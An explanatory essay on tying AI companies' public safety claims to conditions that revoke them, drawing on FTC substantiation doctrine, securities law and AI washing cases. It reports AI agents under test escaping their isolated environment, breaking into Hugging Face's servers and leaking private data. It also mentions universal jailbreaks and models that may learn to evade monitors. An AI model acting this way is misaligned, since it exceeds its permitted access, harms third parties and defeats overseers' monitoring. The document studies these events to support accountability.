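# Binding public AI safety claims to conditions that automatically revoke them

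## Public safety claims and what it means to bind them

AI companies make public claims about the safety of their systems, such as that a model cannot carry out some dangerous task, that a filter stops misuse, or that risky tests run in isolation from the internet. A company binds such a claim by stating, when it makes the claim, an observable event that will end it. If that event occurs, the claim is no longer in force, even if the company still wants to make it.

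OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, reported that in cybersecurity tests two new models, Sol and Terra, were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Between July 11 and 13, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A more capable unreleased model carried out most of the attack, but Sol agents reproduced one exploit and copied private data into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On August 3, OpenAI added material to the web version of the card but left the claim about Sol and Terra unchanged.

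The sentence may still be true, which is part of the difficulty. It describes test results from before July 9, which later events cannot change. Sol did not carry out the July attack alone, and OpenAI had not specified what "hardened" meant. But people read such a sentence as a guide to what the models can do, and for that purpose it had become out of date. On July 21, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in, it wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". If the card had included a condition such as "this statement lapses if any of these models takes part in breaking into another company's live systems", the claim would have lapsed by July 21.

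The earlier warning signs count against a different claim, that tests run in isolation. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet against the rules. OpenAI still described its benchmarks as running in a "highly isolated environment" in the same post that disclosed the breakout. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls this kind of assurance misleading.

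### What counts as a claim

A company makes a public safety claim when it tells customers, investors, regulators or the public that an AI system is safe, or that it has tested, limited or supervised the system in a way that is relevant to safety. Because this is a factual claim, it can be false when the company makes it or become false later. A revocation condition is needed only for the possibility that it becomes false later.

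A promise is about what the company will do. OpenAI wrote in the card that "we will run automated red teaming continuously during deployment", which means attacking its own system to find weak points. If OpenAI stopped, it would break its promise, but no fact it stated on July 9 would become false. The present-tense version, "we are running automated red teaming", is a claim, and someone could check it every day.

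A warranty is a statement of fact or a promise that a seller makes part of the bargain. If it fails, the buyer has a remedy, usually without having to show that the seller was careless or dishonest. For example, a vendor might guarantee a hospital that its triage chatbot passes every emergency to a nurse, with a refund if it does not. A warranty therefore has a built-in consequence, but the seller ordinarily owes the remedy to the buyer, so a patient who read about the chatbot on the vendor's website would get nothing from the refund.

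Opinions are harder to classify because they often depend on factual claims. OpenAI's view that broad access to AI's dual-use cyber capabilities (those useful for both defense and attack) is "currently a net positive" is a judgment about benefits and harms that no test will settle. But it depends on a factual claim in the sentence before it, that in OpenAI's testing, models are better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. That claim can have a revocation condition, and if it is revoked, the opinion loses its main support.

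Some safety statements are vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. OpenAI called the safeguards for the new models "our most robust yet", and it is not clear what would show this to be wrong. It also said that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. That is specific enough to count as a claim, but nobody could check it without knowing what OpenAI counted as potentially harmful and which traffic it measured.

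### Where companies make them

Advertising, including product pages and sales material, is the most familiar place for public AI safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that protects consumers and competition, can act against deceptive advertising. For example, it barred Workado, a seller of software for detecting AI-written text, from making accuracy claims without evidence.

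In a system card, a developer reports what it tested a model for, what it found and which safeguards it added. The card's terms often come from a safety framework, the published rules in which a frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) sets out which risks it tests for and which safeguards each risk level requires. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card rates all three models "High" in cybersecurity but below "Critical", and readers have to consult the company's Preparedness Framework to learn what those ratings mean. Ambiguous wording in a framework therefore affects every card that relies on it. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported.

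Securities filings are documents, such as annual reports and share prospectuses, in which companies give investors legally required information. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives these filings and enforces the federal securities laws. Contracts bind the parties who sign them, and a safety statement in a contract may never become public.

The same claim can appear in several of these places, for different readers and under different laws. A company that withdraws it from a system card may leave it in a sales contract, so effective withdrawal requires a list of where each copy appears.

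### The parts of a bound claim

A bound claim has six parts: the statement, its scope, its evidence, a revocation condition, a monitor and a consequence.

The statement should be a single claim that someone could find false. OpenAI's sentence about cyberattacks is better than most, but the words "autonomous", "end-to-end" and "hardened" each leave room to argue that a given attack does not count.

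A claim's scope specifies the model version, configuration and conditions it covers. On another page about the model, OpenAI stated the cyber result more narrowly: in tests involving the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete exploit by itself "under the conditions tested". OpenAI added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. The July evaluation ran with the models' refusals of cyber tasks reduced and without the filters that protect the public product. An attack under those settings can refute a claim about what the model is able to do, but it provides very little evidence about whether an ordinary customer could get the product to do the same. A claim that does not specify whether it covers the model's abilities or the public product is almost impossible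 to refute.

The evidence is whatever the company has to support the statement when it makes it. Safety engineers sometimes present it as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. This evidence can become outdated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that pre-deployment tests had not captured and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests before restoring it. However, a company can pause a model without revoking any of its published claims.

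The revocation condition is the observable event that ends the claim. Engineers who list defeaters, meaning specific reasons to doubt a safety argument, already have candidates. The hard part is setting the condition at the right level. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours. A universal jailbreak is a way around the safeguards that works across many prohibited requests without redesign. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. A claim that lapsed whenever anyone found a universal jailbreak would probably have lapsed by the end of the next round. At the other extreme, a claim that lapsed only when OpenAI reclassified the model as Critical would leave the decision with OpenAI and give outsiders no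 event to observe.

A monitor is the test, measurement or person that reports whether the event has occurred. It must be running, and its reports must reach someone who can act. Before July, OpenAI had invested heavily in programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The second requirement was not met after the late-May sighting, because the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know what the agents' communications meant.

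Even when a monitor works, a lack of alerts can be misleading. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that examined GPT-5.6 Sol, warned that if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't rule this out, because ruling it out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

The consequence is what follows when the monitor reports the event. It includes at least revocation, which changes the claim's status from in force to no longer in force. It may also include a penalty for the company and retraction, which means telling the people who received the claim that it no longer stands.

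### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs a filter meant to stop prohibited requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, before they reach its model. An ordinary claim on its website might read, "At most 1 in 100 prohibited requests gets past our filter." Here is the same claim in bound form, with invented details.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Statement | At most 1 in 100 prohibited requests gets past the filter. |
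| Scope | Version 3 of the filter, for English text requests in the public chat product. "Prohibited" covers the categories in the usage policy of March 1. |
| Evidence | A test on February 20 in which 31 of 5,000 prohibited requests got past (0.62%). The company keeps the requests and the results. |
| Revocation condition | In any monthly test, 20 or more of 1,000 new prohibited requests get past, or no result appears by the tenth of the month. |
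| Monitor | An outside testing firm, which writes the requests and posts the count on a public page. |
| Consequence | The claim's web page changes at once to "no longer in force". Every customer receives an email within 24 hours, and business customers get a month's fee back. |

The trigger is 20 misses rather than 11 so that chance alone rarely revokes a true claim. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100, a random monthly sample of 1,000 requests will contain 11 or more misses about 42% of the time, but 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. The higher trigger also slows detection, because a filter that lets through 2 in 100 would pass any single monthly test nearly half the time. Without the clause about a missing result, the easiest way to keep the claim in force would be to stop testing.

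A filter's miss rate depends on which requests it is tested on. OpenAI reported that its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in its test set, so it missed roughly 1 in 20 and 1 in 5. But OpenAI had made the set hard on purpose, with borderline cases from real traffic and synthetic examples of behavior it had not yet seen in use. The system would presumably score higher on blunt requests. "1 in 100" therefore means little until the developer specifies which requests count, because a developer can make the claim true by picking easy ones, without improving the filter.

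### What "automatic" can mean

Automatic revocation can refer to any of four steps: detecting the failure, changing the claim's status, telling the audience, or imposing a penalty. A machine can do some of these alone and others only in part.

A program can detect that a condition has been met when the condition is a count or a log entry. In the filter example, it could send the 1,000 requests and count the ones that got past. When the condition depends on what a model's answer means, another model has to judge the answer, which introduces error. Many safety claims are about rare behavior, where this error may be larger. OpenAI, which uses automatic labels to estimate how often its models produce disallowed content, cautions that they may be imprecise, especially for rare behavior.

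Changing the status is the easiest step to automate. Once the count reaches 20, a program can switch the web page to "no longer in force". A company may still want a person to check first, because false alarms are embarrassing. The alert system that OpenAI set up after July for dangerous behavior by its models offers a workable compromise. An automated alert pages staff, and for the most severe alerts they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff still do the pausing, but OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues. The procedure covers activity inside the company, not its public statements, but the same rule could be used to revoke a claim.

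A program that revokes a claim can write to every registered customer and put a dated notice at the top of a page, much as OpenAI placed updates of July 28 and 29 above the original text of its disclosure. But the program cannot reach everyone who saw the claim in a news story or a colleague's slides, and those people may go on believing it for years.

A penalty can take effect automatically only if the company has agreed to it beforehand. The refund in the filter example could go out as soon as the status changes, because the contract already fixes the amount and the trigger. But a fine for deceiving the public requires an agency or a court to establish that the company broke the law, and the company has a right to respond first.

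## The evidence a company must hold for its claims

US law already makes advertising claims conditional on evidence, which a company must have before making the claim. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation. The rule comes from a case the FTC decided in July 1972 about Un-Burn, which Pfizer advertised as ending the pain of sunburn. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In re Pfizer, Inc.*, the FTC had accused Pfizer of implying that it had a scientific basis for the claim when it did not.

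The commissioners' opinion applied to far more than sunburn products. It held that a company broke the law if it advertised without a "reasonable basis", even if its claim was true and the product worked. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a note in the Duke Law Journal, explains that the commissioners treated this as an unfair practice, even though the advertisements had deceived nobody about scientific testing. Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion, recalls that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases "in a major and lasting way". The FTC no longer had to prove a claim false, because it could ask for the company's evidence, and a company with none was in breach.

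Requiring a company to hold evidence for its AI safety claims matters because outsiders can rarely prove those claims false. For example, nobody outside a developer can count the prohibited requests that its filter misses, but an agency can ask the developer what it had counted before it published a number.

The FTC (1984) gave a further reason for the rule in a policy statement on substantiation. Every objective claim about a product implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it, and consumers would rely less on advertising if they knew the company had none. A developer that announces a filter's miss rate without having measured it has therefore misled people about its evidence, even if the filter is excellent. The company must also "possess and rely upon" its evidence, so a study that nobody consulted before writing the advertisement presumably does not count.

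### How much evidence is enough

Unless an advertisement itself promises a certain level of support, the FTC considers six factors when deciding how much evidence a company must hold: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of producing evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable. The earlier claim that at most 1 in 100 prohibited requests gets past the filter is supported by a February test in which 31 of 5,000 did.

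The claim is a specific figure about safety. In a statement on homeopathic drugs, the FTC (2016) wrote that it has generally required "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health, safety and efficacy claims. This means tests or studies that qualified people conduct and evaluate objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. An engineer's impression that the filter works well would not be enough. The February test might be enough, but AI developers have not settled on a standard way to measure a filter's miss rate, so the requirement for generally accepted methods is hard to meet.

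The product is another reason to require strong evidence, because its users never see the requests that other people send and so cannot check the claim. An initial decision in the FTC's *American Home Products* (1981) similarly found that people's expectations, which come partly from advertising, make it harder for them to judge how well an over-the-counter painkiller works.

A false claim could have severe consequences, because the filter is there to stop people from getting help with weapons, and the victims might never have used the product. This favors requiring stronger evidence. The benefits of a true claim favor requiring less, because buyers can compare filters only if developers publish figures, and a developer that needed a year of trials before publishing one might publish nothing. Cost is a weaker reason to accept less evidence here than it is for medicines. The FTC has generally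 expected well-designed trials on people for claims that a product treats disease, whereas a developer can run 5,000 requests through a filter quickly. The main expense is paying people who know how to get around filters to write new requests.

Experts would probably object to the choice of requests before the number. If the true miss rate were 1 in 100, a random sample of 5,000 would contain 31 or fewer misses less than 1% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But an expert who knew how often the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks would not accept a fixed list of requests as evidence about determined attackers. The February test probably gives the company a reasonable basis for a claim about the kinds of request it tested, but it would not support the broader claim that people cannot get dangerous help from the product.

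### Claims that state their own proof

The FTC applies a stricter rule when an advertisement cites evidence for its claim, with phrases such as "tests prove" or "studies show". The company must then have at least the evidence it advertised, and the FTC cannot lower that requirement by weighing costs and benefits. If the developer wrote "Independent tests show that at most 1 in 100 prohibited requests gets past our filter", its own February test would not be enough, however carefully it was run.

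The same rule applies when an advertisement only implies that it has supporting evidence. A figure as precise as 1 in 100 probably implies that somebody measured it, even if the advertisement never mentions a test.

A bound claim almost always falls under this rule, because the company publishes its evidence and names its monitor. If the developer promises on its page that an outside firm tests the filter every month, it needs those monthly tests. If the firm stops testing in April, the developer no longer has the support it advertised, even if the filter works as well as before. Binding a claim therefore means the company must keep more evidence.

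### Reasonable consumers and material claims

A company with plenty of evidence can still mislead people by how it words a claim. Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about the product.

The agency asks how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand the advertisement as a whole. It takes into account how much that audience knows, so it judges advertisements aimed at doctors differently from those aimed at children. If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A hospital's software buyer might look up what "prohibited" means in the filter's usage policy, but a parent probably would not. The developer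 also can't rely on accurate details further down, since reasonable people may read only the headline. If it advertises a model as "safe", linking to a long system card may not protect it from liability.

Safety claims usually meet the FTC's materiality requirement, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. It is less clear whether a system card is addressed to consumers, since many of its readers are researchers and journalists, and the FTC's test concerns consumers' choices about a product. If a company copies a sentence from the card onto a sales page, that sentence is clearly addressed to consumers.

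### When good evidence later fails

Suppose the February test was sound, but in May the company tests the same filter again and 3 in 100 requests get past. The 1984 policy statement has no rule on when a company must withdraw a claim, but it supports an argument for one.

A company needs a reasonable basis for a claim before publishing it, so the FTC judges the evidence the company had at that time. If a company published a claim in February based on a sound test, a contrary result in May does not make the February publication a violation.

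A company that repeats a claim makes it again. This step is the most open to dispute, because the FTC's policy statement never mentions repetition. A company could argue that it had good evidence when it launched its campaign and that every later advertisement belongs to that campaign. But the FTC's reason for the rule is that people assume a company has a basis for what it says, and someone who first reads the advertisement in June assumes the company has that basis in June.

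By June, the company knows the result of the May test. It still has the February result, but few experts would call that a reasonable basis for the claim after a newer test of the same filter contradicted it. So the company must stop repeating the claim or change it. More generally, a company must keep its evidence current for as long as it repeats a claim.

Under this argument, a company must act on bad results it has, but it is less clear that it must look for them. Because a new test costs little and attackers keep inventing new methods, experts would probably expect a company to test a filter regularly. The argument also does not help people who heard the claim in March. The company can quietly drop the claim, and this rule does not require it to tell anyone why, though an order for corrective advertising could.

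A claim that a company makes once and leaves on a web page is the hardest case. The company could be making the claim to each new visitor for as long as the page stays up, or only on the day it posted the page, as with a press release. The first view seems better for a product page, which the company controls and uses to win customers in June just as it did in February. It also fits the 1983 statement, under which the FTC considers the whole "course of dealing" with a customer, including facts that the seller left out. A customer who bought in June could reasonably complain that the company didn't mention the May test.

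A dated system card is different because the date gives readers some reason to treat the results as a record of that day. This helps OpenAI defend the claim about Sol and Terra in its GPT-5.6 card. But OpenAI added material to the web version after the Hugging Face break-in, and readers who see recent additions may assume that the rest is still right. Neither FTC statement settles how to treat a dated card that was later updated.

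The FTC's explicit rules on evidence that appears after a claim mostly concern evidence that helps the company. The FTC may consider such evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the company's earlier evidence was adequate, and how broad an order should be. If a developer makes an unsupported claim in February, a good test result in May might persuade the FTC not to bring a case, but it would not make the February claim lawful. A company also cannot replace inadequate earlier evidence with something entirely new.

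The FTC can also use later unfavorable evidence if it charges that a claim was false, because a footnote to the statement limits the distinction between earlier and later evidence to charges that a company lacked substantiation. In such a case, the May test could help show that the filter was already missing more than 1 in 100 requests in February.

### Correcting and updating in securities law

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in securities law for decades, and they distinguish two duties. The duty to correct applies to a statement that was false when the company made it, even if the company believed it. The duty to update, if it exists, applies to a statement that was true when made but became false because of later events. *The Duties to Correct and Update* (2015), a survey of the cases by Mendelsohn and Brush, found that courts are more willing to accept the duty to correct.

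The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit recognizes no duty to update a statement that was accurate when made, as Judge Easterbrook (2001) explained in *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories*. Abbott filed its annual report on March 9, 1999. Eight days later the US Food and Drug Administration sent it a letter threatening severe consequences over quality control in its diagnostics division. By November Abbott had agreed to pay a $100 million fine and take 125 products off the market. People who had bought shares in the meantime sued and lost, because nothing in the report had been wrong on March 9. Easterbrook wrote that a company must correct a report of $500 million in income if the true figure was $400 million, but has nothing to correct if it forecasts $125 million for the next quarter and earns $100 million.

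This reflects a choice about how often companies must disclose information. US companies report to investors periodically, and between reports they may stay silent unless a specific law requires disclosure, as California's SB 53 does for some matters at frontier AI developers. Easterbrook thought that a general duty to update would turn periodic disclosure into continuous disclosure, a change only Congress or, within limits, the SEC could make. But he accepted that a prospectus must be accurate whenever a company uses it to sell shares, not just on the day it is filed. This is the closest securities law comes to the argument about a product page.

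Several other appeals courts accept that a duty to update might exist while a statement is still "alive", meaning that reasonable investors still rely on it, but they define the duty so narrowly that it rarely applies, usually to drastic events such as a takeover, merger or liquidation. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware declined to apply it to forecasts for a new video game, even though the game's series brought in 99% of the publisher's sales, according to A&O Shearman's *District of Delaware Dismisses Securities Fraud Action By Investment Firm* (2025). A worse miss rate for one filter is a smaller change, so it almost certainly would not trigger the duty either.

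In 2019 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that could have settled the disagreement. According to The D&O Diary's *Supreme Court Denies Cert Petition in Duty to Update Case* (2019), the petitioners argued that no duty to update could logically exist, and the investors replied that the lower court had merely applied the familiar duty to correct. The two sides did not even agree on which duty was at issue. *The Duty to Update*, a law review article, argues that efforts to separate the duties have not made the case law consistent.

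With AI safety claims, it would be even harder to separate claims that were false when made from those that became false later. If the company finds in May that a grading error hid 100 misses in the February test, the original claim was false and the company should correct it. If attackers invented a new trick in April, the claim may have been true in February and false by May, and investors might not learn this until the next periodic report. Often the company will not know which happened, because a harder set of requests can reveal a weakness that was there all along. A revocation condition avoids this question because the claim lapses when a monthly test finds too many misses, whatever caused them.

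The duty to correct can still apply to technical claims. Mendelsohn and Brush describe a suit against NASDAQ over statements about the speed and reliability of its trading platform before Facebook's share offering. Investors alleged that NASDAQ's later tests had revealed design flaws and that it failed to correct its statements. The court let the claim proceed because the statements concerned verifiable, existing facts. However, courts may excuse a company for not disclosing contrary information that is unreliable. In another case, a company did not have to disclose a tentative internal estimate that conflicted with its published forecasts. A developer would surely cite that case to justify not disclosing one bad red-team result.

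When a duty to update does apply, withdrawing the statement may be enough. A court considering Pfizer's early remarks about an Alzheimer's drug said that any duty would have ended when the company told investors to "draw no conclusion" from its interim results. Pfizer did not have to publish the results. Revoking a claim is therefore easier than fully explaining what went wrong, and a company could do it before it had worked that out. One appeals court has suggested that a company retract a statement promptly, preferably in the same medium as the original.

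### Opinions and silence

A company can also avoid stating a fact by offering an opinion. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused the company of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds sued it. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong.

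Its example was a chief executive who says her company's TVs have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor introduced a sharper TV a month earlier, her statement is false, even if she didn't know about it. If she instead says "I believe" our TVs have the highest resolution, her statement is true as long as she believes it. The same wording would protect a developer that says "we believe no known method gets past our filter" after someone has posted such a method online.

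The protection has limits, because readers of a formal document expect an opinion to have some basis. "We believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead investors if the company consulted no lawyer or its lawyers advised the opposite, but not merely because one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior ones. Readers also expect more checking behind a specific opinion than a general one. "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests that someone counted them. A developer that told investors "we believe this model is safe to release" could be liable if it had run no safety tests or had ignored its safety team's contrary conclusion, though not just because one tester disagreed.

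Omnicare does not create a duty to revise an opinion later. Under the statute at issue, a share registration statement is judged by whether it was untrue or misleading when it took effect, not by what the company learned later.

A company is safer still if it says nothing. The Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil that typically contained about 3% sulfur. A UN agency had capped the sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. Its share price fell 41% when it announced a drop in storage contracts, partly because the market for that oil had declined. The Court held unanimously that Rule 10b-5(b), an SEC rule against securities fraud, covers half-truths but not pure omissions, so investors who sue under it must identify a statement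 that the missing information made misleading. The Second Circuit has since applied this requirement in upholding the dismissal of another suit, as Schreiber, Harmon and LeCrone note in *Second Circuit Cites Macquarie in Affirming Dismissal of Putative Securities Class Action*. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements.

Under the ruling, an AI developer takes less legal risk by saying nothing than by disclosing only part of what it knows. A developer that never mentions its filter to investors cannot be liable under that rule merely for omitting that the filter got worse. If it praises the February result again in June without mentioning the May test, it risks telling a half-truth. Warnings can mislead in the same way. After a Second Circuit ruling about the exercise company Peloton, Mondaq's *Potential Liability for Failure to Update Hypothetical Risk Factor Disclosure*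 advised companies to consider revising any filing that describes a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A developer that warned investors its agents "could" escape a test environment, after some had already escaped, would invite the same complaint.

Binding a claim makes it riskier for a company to stay silent when circumstances change. If the company's web page lists the claim as "in force" beside its revocation condition, the company is asserting that the claim holds now. If the condition occurs and the company doesn't update the page, it has left up a false statement, and a plaintiff can point to the exact words. The company would also find it hard to argue that the page only recorded what it believed when it published the claim.

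### "Safe" and "responsible"

Many safety statements are too vague for these requirements to apply. The FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But it rejected that defense from a seller who advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent weight to the seller's other exaggerated claims.

Courts make a similar distinction for investors. A vague word gives a company less protection when the company knows a specific fact that contradicts it. In the Alzheimer's drug case, the court found "spectacular" too vague to need updating. But in a suit against Yahoo, a court thought that calling the strategy for the payment service Alipay "fantastic" was specific enough to create a duty to correct, once Yahoo learned that it had already lost its control rights over the service. Yahoo was not liable on that point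 because it had corrected the statement within a reasonable time.

"Responsible" is probably easier for a company to defend than "safe". "We build AI responsibly" describes an attitude, and it is hard to think of a test result that would refute it. The sentence becomes riskier next to "we test every model before release", because readers may take "responsibly" as a summary of such facts. "Safe" is closer to a factual claim, especially when the company specifies for whom. A parent who reads "safe for children" will assume that the company checked. Skadden's *Inside the Courts* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a federal court in Tennessee allowed much of an investor suit to go forward over the safety and reliability of Shoals Technologies' solar products.

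All this gives developers a reason to avoid precise claims. A developer that publishes "at most 1 in 100" needs a measurement to support the figure, must watch for results that contradict it, and gives plaintiffs a specific statement to cite against it. Publishing "we take safety seriously" creates almost none of these burdens, and the developer can leave that statement on its website after the filter fails.

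## How AI washing cases end in withdrawn claims

Some companies make specific claims about their AI, and regulators have forced several of them to stop. Lawyers call the offense AI washing: making false or exaggerated claims about a product's use of AI or about what its AI can do. Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts binding duties without admitting the allegations.

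In the two best-documented federal cases, against Workado and Evolv, someone outside the company had evidence against the claim long before any order. In each case, the claim ended only after a regulator learned of the evidence, investigated and negotiated a settlement.

| Company | Claim | Evidence against it, and who had it | Dates | Notice and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text is 98% accurate | It caught about 53% of AI-written text that was not academic; the model's developers | Complaint April 2025, final order August 2025 | Email to subscribers; no payment |
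| Evolv | Its scanners detect all weapons | They could not reliably detect guns or bombs; a security research firm, then the BBC | Claim 2021, tests reported 2022, order December 2024 | Email letting some schools cancel; no payment |
| Pieces | Its medical summaries contain fewer than 1 severe error in 100,000 | The rate was "likely inaccurate"; Texas investigators | Agreement September 2024 | Must explain its error rates to customers; no payment |
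| Tesla | Its cars have "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | The cars need a driver's supervision; California's vehicle regulator | Claims from May 2021, ruling December 2025, "Autopilot" dropped by February 2026 | Avoided a 30-day suspension of sales |
| Air AI | Customers will earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days | Customers lost about $19 million; the FTC | Complaint 2025, settlement 2026 | $50,000 for customers, out of an $18 million judgment |
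| CMG and two other marketing firms | Their AI listens to conversations near smart devices to target advertisements | They had no such tool; the FTC | Settlement May 2026 | $930,000 for customers |

Companies seldom announce the day they take a claim down, so most of these dates are those of complaints, rulings and settlements.

### Workado

Workado, an Arizona company, sold subscriptions to a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the claim was false or unsupported, because the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose writing in independent testing.

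Those tests were independent of Workado but not of the model's developers. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* reports that, according to the complaint, Workado took the model from Hugging Face and did not build or train it. The developers had trained the model only on academic writing, and in their own tests it caught 53.2% of non-academic AI-written text. Workado's users mostly submitted marketing content. The company could have run a similar test at any time and found the problem with a few hundred samples.

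An FTC official said that the tool "did no better than a coin toss", which may be slightly unfair. The model caught 53% of AI-written texts. Tossing a coin would catch about half of them too, but it would also wrongly flag half of all human-written texts, and the 53% figure doesn't show how often Workado's tool did that. Even if it rarely did, 53% is far below the claimed 98%.

It is unclear when Workado began making the claim. The claim named Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, so it was probably more than a year old when the FTC acted. Workado had agreed to settle by April 2025, but the FTC then took public comments and did not issue the final order until August 21.

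The FTC's final *Decision and Order* bars Workado from making any claim about how well its detectors work, not only the 98% claim, unless it has good evidence both when it first makes the claim and every time it repeats it. The FTC's 1984 policy statement left open whether a company needs current evidence to repeat a claim, but the order requires it of Workado. The evidence must also be sufficient in "timeliness". The matching clause of the FTC (2024) order against Evolv does not use that word and requires evidence "at the time such representation is made".

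The Workado order lets the company rely on an old test if experts in the field accept it as current. For a detector of AI writing, they probably wouldn't accept one for long, since new models keep changing what AI writing looks like. CyberScoop read the order more strictly, as requiring the company to repeat its tests every time it makes a claim. The order doesn't specify whether leaving a claim on a web page counts as making it again each day.

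Workado must keep the evidence behind each claim for five years after last making it, along with any test, study or complaint that "contradicts, qualifies, or otherwise calls into question" the claim. The company therefore has to collect in one place the reasons for withdrawing a claim. But it doesn't have to send them to the FTC unless the agency asks, and it files routine compliance reports only once a year for four years.

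The order also sets the wording of an email that Workado had to send, within 180 days, to every subscriber it could identify. In the email, Workado says that it made the 98% claim, that "The FTC says we didn't have proof", and that it has stopped making the claim. Workado doesn't mention the 53% figure, and says it hopes customers will keep using the tool as a guide to improve their writing. A teacher who had relied on the detector to accuse a student of cheating would learn from the email that the company lacked proof, but not how badly the model had done in tests, and the student, who never subscribed, would not get the email.

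Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to add to the order a requirement that Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The second group also wanted Workado to post the tool's accuracy online and tell subscribers that they could cancel. The FTC declined, saying the order's existing terms were adequate.

The FTC's earlier description of the order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), included something close to what the groups wanted. Workado would have had to post a description of its evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although one of its definitions still refers to the provision by title, and the FTC told both groups that it was issuing the order without modifications. The provision would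 have let outsiders check each new claim against its evidence, but they now depend on the FTC to ask for that evidence.

Workado paid nothing, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), but each violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088. The company therefore has much more reason to be careful with its next claim than it had with the first.

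### Evidence that outsiders already had

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons at the doors of schools, hospitals and stadiums. In 2021 its chief executive said the company had signatures for "All the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives." The next year the BBC reported on tests in which the system could not reliably detect guns or bombs. IPVM, which researches security products, had prompted the disclosure with a freedom of information request.

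In October 2022 a student was stabbed at school with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through an Evolv scanner. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which produced a false alarm rate of 50%, according to the FTC. The agency sued and settled in November 2024, about two years after the stabbing and the first BBC report.

Evolv seems to have changed its marketing in response to bad publicity. Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* describes how, after IPVM's reporting, the company's slogans moved from ending "the active shooter and terrorist threat" to "creating safer experiences". A single attack could have discredited the earlier promise, whereas the new one is so vague that hardly anything could. Publicity can therefore make a company drop a claim sooner than an order does, but the company chooses the replacement and need not tell earlier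 customers that anything has changed.

The schools also had evidence about another of Evolv's claims, that its scanners ignore harmless items. Cera and Koppelman obtained records from Dorchester County, Maryland, where the scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months, or almost one for every four scans. Staff confirmed 123 weapons, about one for every 270 alerts. The article is otherwise friendly to Evolv, and its publisher's affiliated fund held Evolv shares, so there is little reason to think it exaggerates these numbers. A company could easily tie its claim to a count like this one, which the county was already keeping.

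The settlement required Evolv to email certain schools within seven days of the court's order, using wording set by the FTC, and to let them cancel their contracts within 60 days. Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 eligible customers stayed. Some had tested the scanners themselves and were satisfied. Evolv's interim chief executive told the BBC that the inquiry was about "past marketing language", not how well the system worked.

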